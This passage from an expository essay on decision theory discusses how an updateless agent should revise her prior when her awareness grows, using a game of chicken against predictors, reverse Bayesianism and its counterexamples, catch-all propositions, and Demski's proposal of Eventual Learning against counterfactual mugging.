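3. A more guarded open-minded agent does the same, unless changing her policy would let somebody exploit her. In that case she keeps to a policy that she found acceptable before the discovery.

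As a deliberately unrealistic example, Macé and colleagues imagine an agent who spreads her prior evenly over the types she knows of, so that $p$ becomes 1/2. The three responses then have these values:

| Response | Against an ordinary predictor | Against one that always dares | Average by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the discovery | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Follow the policy she should have chosen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
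| Do so only if nobody can exploit it | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The open-minded agent is still updateless. The discovery changes her prior over which type she is facing, but when she chooses, she doesn't update that prior on the approaching car. Suppose she concludes that $p$ should have been 5%. Always daring is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she drives on. An ordinary predictor would have foreseen this policy and swerved, so she can infer that a crash is coming, but she still doesn't swerve. An updateful agent who made the same inference would swerve however small $p$ had been.

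### Why she cannot also be safe from exploitation

When $p = 1/2$, the open-minded agent swerves once she has seen the predictor dare. An ordinary predictor can foresee this, so it dares in order to make her aware of the other type, and she swerves. She gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 by ignoring the discovery. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making her aware of something and her best policy afterwards earns less against that adversary than her old policy would have.

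She is safe from this only if she dares even after the discovery. Under her revised prior that policy is worth −5, so whenever $p$ is above 1/10 she cannot both follow the policy she now thinks was best from the start and be unexploitable. The same conflict arises wherever an adversary can reveal a fact that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour, if the change makes her do worse against that adversary but better on average over all the worlds she considers.

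Macé and colleagues prefer the second response because they think the third gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. An agent who endorses her revised prior, and will follow only the policy that is best under it, has to accept that ordinary predictors will sometimes exploit her. The late discovery doesn't cause this loss, because an agent who had known about both types all along and had the same $p$ would also have planned to swerve, and ordinary predictors would have dared against her too.

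But in a commitment race, opponents have a reason to deliberately behave unexpectedly. If the agent gives every newly discovered type the same share of her prior as ordinary predictors, types that always dare will take up at least half of it, and she will always give way. If she instead estimates how often such opponents arise, she may put $p$ at 1% and dare, and then nobody gains by surprising her. Macé and colleagues suggest that she consider how her opponents are produced, including whether evolution might favour a preference for crashing.

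She might also decide at some point to close her mind. Macé and colleagues think she would want to do this only if open-mindedness took more computation, if it might lead her to beliefs or preferences that she doesn't now endorse, or if other agents responded to it differently. For example, an opponent may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make the policy a more effective commitment.

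### What the revised prior should be

Whether the driver should swerve depends on $p$, and she had no value for $p$ before her discovery. The best-known rule for revising beliefs in such cases is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. Under this rule, the possibilities that an agent already knew about keep their relative probabilities. If $A$ and $B$ are two of them, and $P^+$ gives the probabilities after the discovery, then

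$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}.$$

Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that tomorrow will be cold and rainy and a 10% chance that it will be cold and snowy. Then it occurs to you that it might be misty. If you give mist 20% and scale everything else down proportionally, the first two chances become 32% and 8%, and their ratio is still four to one.

The rule does not help the driver, because every value of $p$ satisfies it. It puts no limit on the probability of the new possibility, and there are no old proportions to preserve because she had considered only one type of predictor.

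Even when the rule gives an answer, that answer can be wrong. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) imagines that you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think there is a 50% probability that the singer is the landlord and a 50% probability that it is Bob. Bob is a tenant, so you also think there is a 50% probability that the singer is a tenant. Then you realise that there might be a second tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism, the landlord must stay as likely as Bob and as likely as "a tenant". Bob and "a tenant" must therefore stay equally likely, which leaves zero probability that the singer is the second tenant.

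The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson had already found other counterexamples, in which the discovery affects the relative likelihood of the old possibilities. Suppose the skipper finds her new mooring rope in two pieces and thinks it three times as likely that somebody cut it as that it broke by accident. If it then occurs to her that the shop may have sold her faulty rope, she should think an accident relatively more likely than before. Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to pairs of possibilities whose relative likelihood the discovery doesn't affect.

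They did not design this restriction for Mahtani's case, but it gives a good result for the singer. You can put the landlord and Bob at 40% each and the second tenant at 20%. Mahtani then describes a fair coin whose tails side, you believe, always shows a lion. You learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same as in the flat, with heads in place of the landlord and the lion in place of Bob, so the restricted rule keeps heads and the lion equally likely. Giving Stonehenge any probability then makes tails more likely than heads, which is absurd for a fair coin. Stonehenge's probability should come entirely from the lion's. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction will give the right results, and that we have to look at the dispositions an agent already has towards possibilities it isn't aware of.

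In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) adds a case in which you know nothing about Jan's political views, so you give probability one third each to her being liberal, centrist or conservative. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions one quarter. This raises the probability that she is a liberal from a third to a half, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

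Pettigrew then takes six arguments for the usual rule of conditioning on new evidence and applies them to awareness growth. All six agree about evidence, but they disagree about awareness:

| Arguments | What they require when awareness grows | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two that rank plans for updating by their expected value | Nothing at all | The agent cannot calculate the value of a plan for discoveries it can't describe |
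| Two that rule out plans with a guaranteed loss, in money or in accuracy | The old probabilities must be a weighted average of the new ones the agent might adopt | Almost any change passes if some other discovery would have led to the opposite change |
| Two that judge new probabilities directly by the old ones | No change to old probabilities if the discovery splits an old possibility, and nothing if it adds one | The first half forbids the reasonable revision about Jan |

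The difficulty with the first pair also affects policies. An agent can prepare for evidence by listing what it might observe, but it cannot list its future discoveries, because considering a specific discovery means having already made it. For example, the driver's earlier self could not have written "if it occurs to me that some predictors always dare, then swerve" without becoming aware of those predictors.

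In Pettigrew's own view, old probabilities have authority only while the agent still sees the world through them. They tend to lose that authority when the agent realises that, had it known of the new possibility, it would have started with different probabilities and so would have different beliefs today. Usually only some of its beliefs are affected. Learning about a new political position may unsettle the agent's beliefs about Jan, but not its estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

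The open-minded driver asks almost the same question when she revises her prior. However, Pettigrew describes when people do abandon their old probabilities, and doesn't think any norm determines when they should. He also assumes that several starting points can be equally rational. If so, "the prior I should have had" may not correspond to a single value of $p$, and reasonable drivers could choose values above or below 1/10. Some philosophers hold that a given body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities, which would settle the value of $p$ in principle, but they disagree about how to find that set.

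### Making room for the unknown

An agent may know that its list of possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing. It could then add a *catch-all*, a proposition such as "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers reject catch-alls because they see no principled way to choose their probability. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that this is no reason to give them up. She defends orthodox Bayesianism, in which the space of possibilities never changes and agents learn to draw finer distinctions within it. For example, someone holding a wrapped book may have thought only of novels and poems. When he thinks of short stories, he divides "neither" into short stories and everything else.

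If de Canson is right, the driver's earlier self may partly determine $p$. Suppose she had given ordinary predictors 95% and left 5% for anything else. If she keeps those figures when she discovers the type that always dares, she can give that type at most 5%, so she drives on. If she had left 20%, she might swerve. But she had no obvious basis for choosing 5% over 20%, and Pettigrew would add that the discovery itself may lead her to abandon either figure.

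The catch-all can also affect her choice before she discovers anything. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, discuss decisions such as whether to have a child. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that nobody can make this choice rationally in advance, because only parents know what being a parent is like. Steele and Stefánsson agree that a prospective parent doesn't know what the possible experiences are, and they represent this by adding a column headed "??" to her decision table.

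Other people can sometimes infer how she values that column from her preferences. If she would rather become a parent in every case she can describe, but on the whole prefers to stay childless, she must expect the cases she can't describe to count strongly against parenthood. To reach such a valuation in the first place, she should ask how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would judge the outcome. If she is unsure, she can average over the possible answers:

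$$v(f(E)) = \sum_i P(v_i^+)\, v_i^+(f(E)).$$

Here $f$ is an option, $E$ is an event (which may be the catch-all), and each $v_i^+$ is a set of values she might hold once her awareness has grown. The formula assumes that nothing else about her changes for the worse, that she doesn't expect her probabilities for the events to change, and that she has no preference about which values she ends up with.

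The same method could have kept the driver from committing. Suppose she assigns a 20% probability to meeting an opponent she hasn't thought of. She has no idea what such opponents are like, but she guesses that her more aware self would value always daring against them at −10 with 60% probability and at 0 with 40% probability. The average is −6, which makes the policy worth −1.2 overall. If giving way is worth −1 against any opponent, she does better to plan on giving way.

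Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn from similar past decisions how probable it is that they will come to make particular judgements about possibilities they have not imagined. Simon Grant and John Quiggin, writing about interference with the environment, suggest the rule that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would draw finer distinctions, since a change of career may bring both moderately good and moderately bad surprises. They accept that their principle may rarely apply, because the agent must have in mind the judgements it might come to make. A driver in an entirely new kind of contest also has little past experience to learn from.

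### Facing facts eventually

The driver revised her prior because she had thought of something new. An agent may also come to think that its prior was badly chosen, even if the prior left out no possibilities. Demski discusses this case in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024).

Omega, the predictor from the counterfactual mugging, asks for \$100 because a coin landed one way. If it had landed the other way, Omega would have given \$10,000 to an agent that pays when asked. The next week Omega returns with the same offer, based on the *same* toss, and says it will return every week forever. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of \$4,950 a week, so an updateless agent never stops. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have paid \$10,000 because of a coin result that didn't happen. Some readers were happy to keep paying, and Demski conceded that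 the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition.

He thinks a second example makes the point better. In it, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse offers like Omega's. An updateless agent with this prior will refuse Omega's offer on Earth if the lizards' reward is large enough. Agents need broad priors to learn what world they are in, but a broad prior is likely to include something like Lizard World.

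In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Wei Dai pointed out that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem. A Bayesian might avoid apples all his life because his prior contains a god who rewards this after death. Dai thought a reasonable prior would handle both cases. Demski replied that updateless agents are worse off because they keep giving Lizard World its original weight, however long they have lived on Earth. Another reader suggested that lizards with opposite tastes might cancel each other out. Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel.

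His suggested remedy is to let the prior move forward in time. Write $P_t$ for the beliefs the agent would have at time $t$ if it had updated on everything so far. Under a condition that Demski calls *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time $t$ follows the policy that is best according to $P_{f(t)}$, where $f(t)$ lags behind $t$ but grows without limit. (Policy selection uses a similar function to choose which day's beliefs determine the policy.) If $f(t) = t/2$, an agent that learns the result of a toss in week 150 will pay Omega for it until week 300, when its prior includes that result. The agent can therefore still gain from new tosses, and no fact or lizard can bind it forever.

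Demski imagines a critic who objects that UDT departs from what looks best in the moment only when the prior gives a good reason, and that this agent ends up ignoring those reasons. He answers that a reason given by the prior is only as good as the prior. When the critic proposes giving an AI exactly the human prior, Demski points out that nobody knows that prior perfectly, and asks whether the AI should be updateless about what the human prior is. The critic then supposes that people have narrowed it down to two candidates but can't tell which is right, and concludes that the AI should find out instead of settling for the policy that does best on average over both. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors. He argues that some compromise between updating and not updating seems necessary, but doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

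He also gives a rough calculation in which the two outcomes of the toss bargain with each other. The agent has \$500 and Omega will come five times. As in the Nash bargaining solution, the agent maximises the product of what it ends up with in each case:

| Times the agent agrees to pay | Wealth if Omega gives | Wealth if Omega collects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$500 | \$500 | 250,000 |
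| 1 | \$10,500 | \$400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | \$20,500 | \$300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | \$30,500 | \$200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | \$40,500 | \$100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | \$50,500 | \$0 | 0 |

It should agree twice and then refuse. Demski calls this hand-wavy because the self that pays gets nothing in return, so it has no motive to bargain. He has to suppose that the deal is part of a larger one.

### Whether she has kept her commitment

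Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* argues against excusing decision rules that fail only agents who can't bind themselves. It also proposes that an agent should estimate its initial probabilities and act on the plan that is best by those probabilities, whether or not it ever bound itself to that plan. Meacham doesn't discuss awareness growth there, but the open-minded driver does much the same thing, using the initial probabilities she would have had if she had been more aware. Both agents work out now what it would have been best to promise earlier, even if they made no promise.

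A driver who vowed to dare, whatever happened, and then swerves has broken her vow by ordinary standards. She has kept a commitment only if she had instead committed to follow whatever policy she would, with fuller awareness, judge to have been best from the start. She could have made this commitment sincerely, since people can expect to make discoveries without knowing what they will be. But her opponents can rely on it less than on the simple vow, because they have to predict what she will discover and what probability she will then assign to it.

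It would not bind her if she could choose that probability to suit the moment. With a car coming straight at her, she would be tempted to set $p$ at 11%, which would let her swerve. She is still bound if she sets $p$ as she would have if she had first read about the idea in a book, and if that gives 5%, she has to drive on and crash. If seeing the car raises the figure, she is in effect updating, and anyone willing to drive at her can make her swerve. Pettigrew's argument suggests that reasonable principles may allow both 5% and 11%, so she would need to decide how to set her priors before she meets the car.
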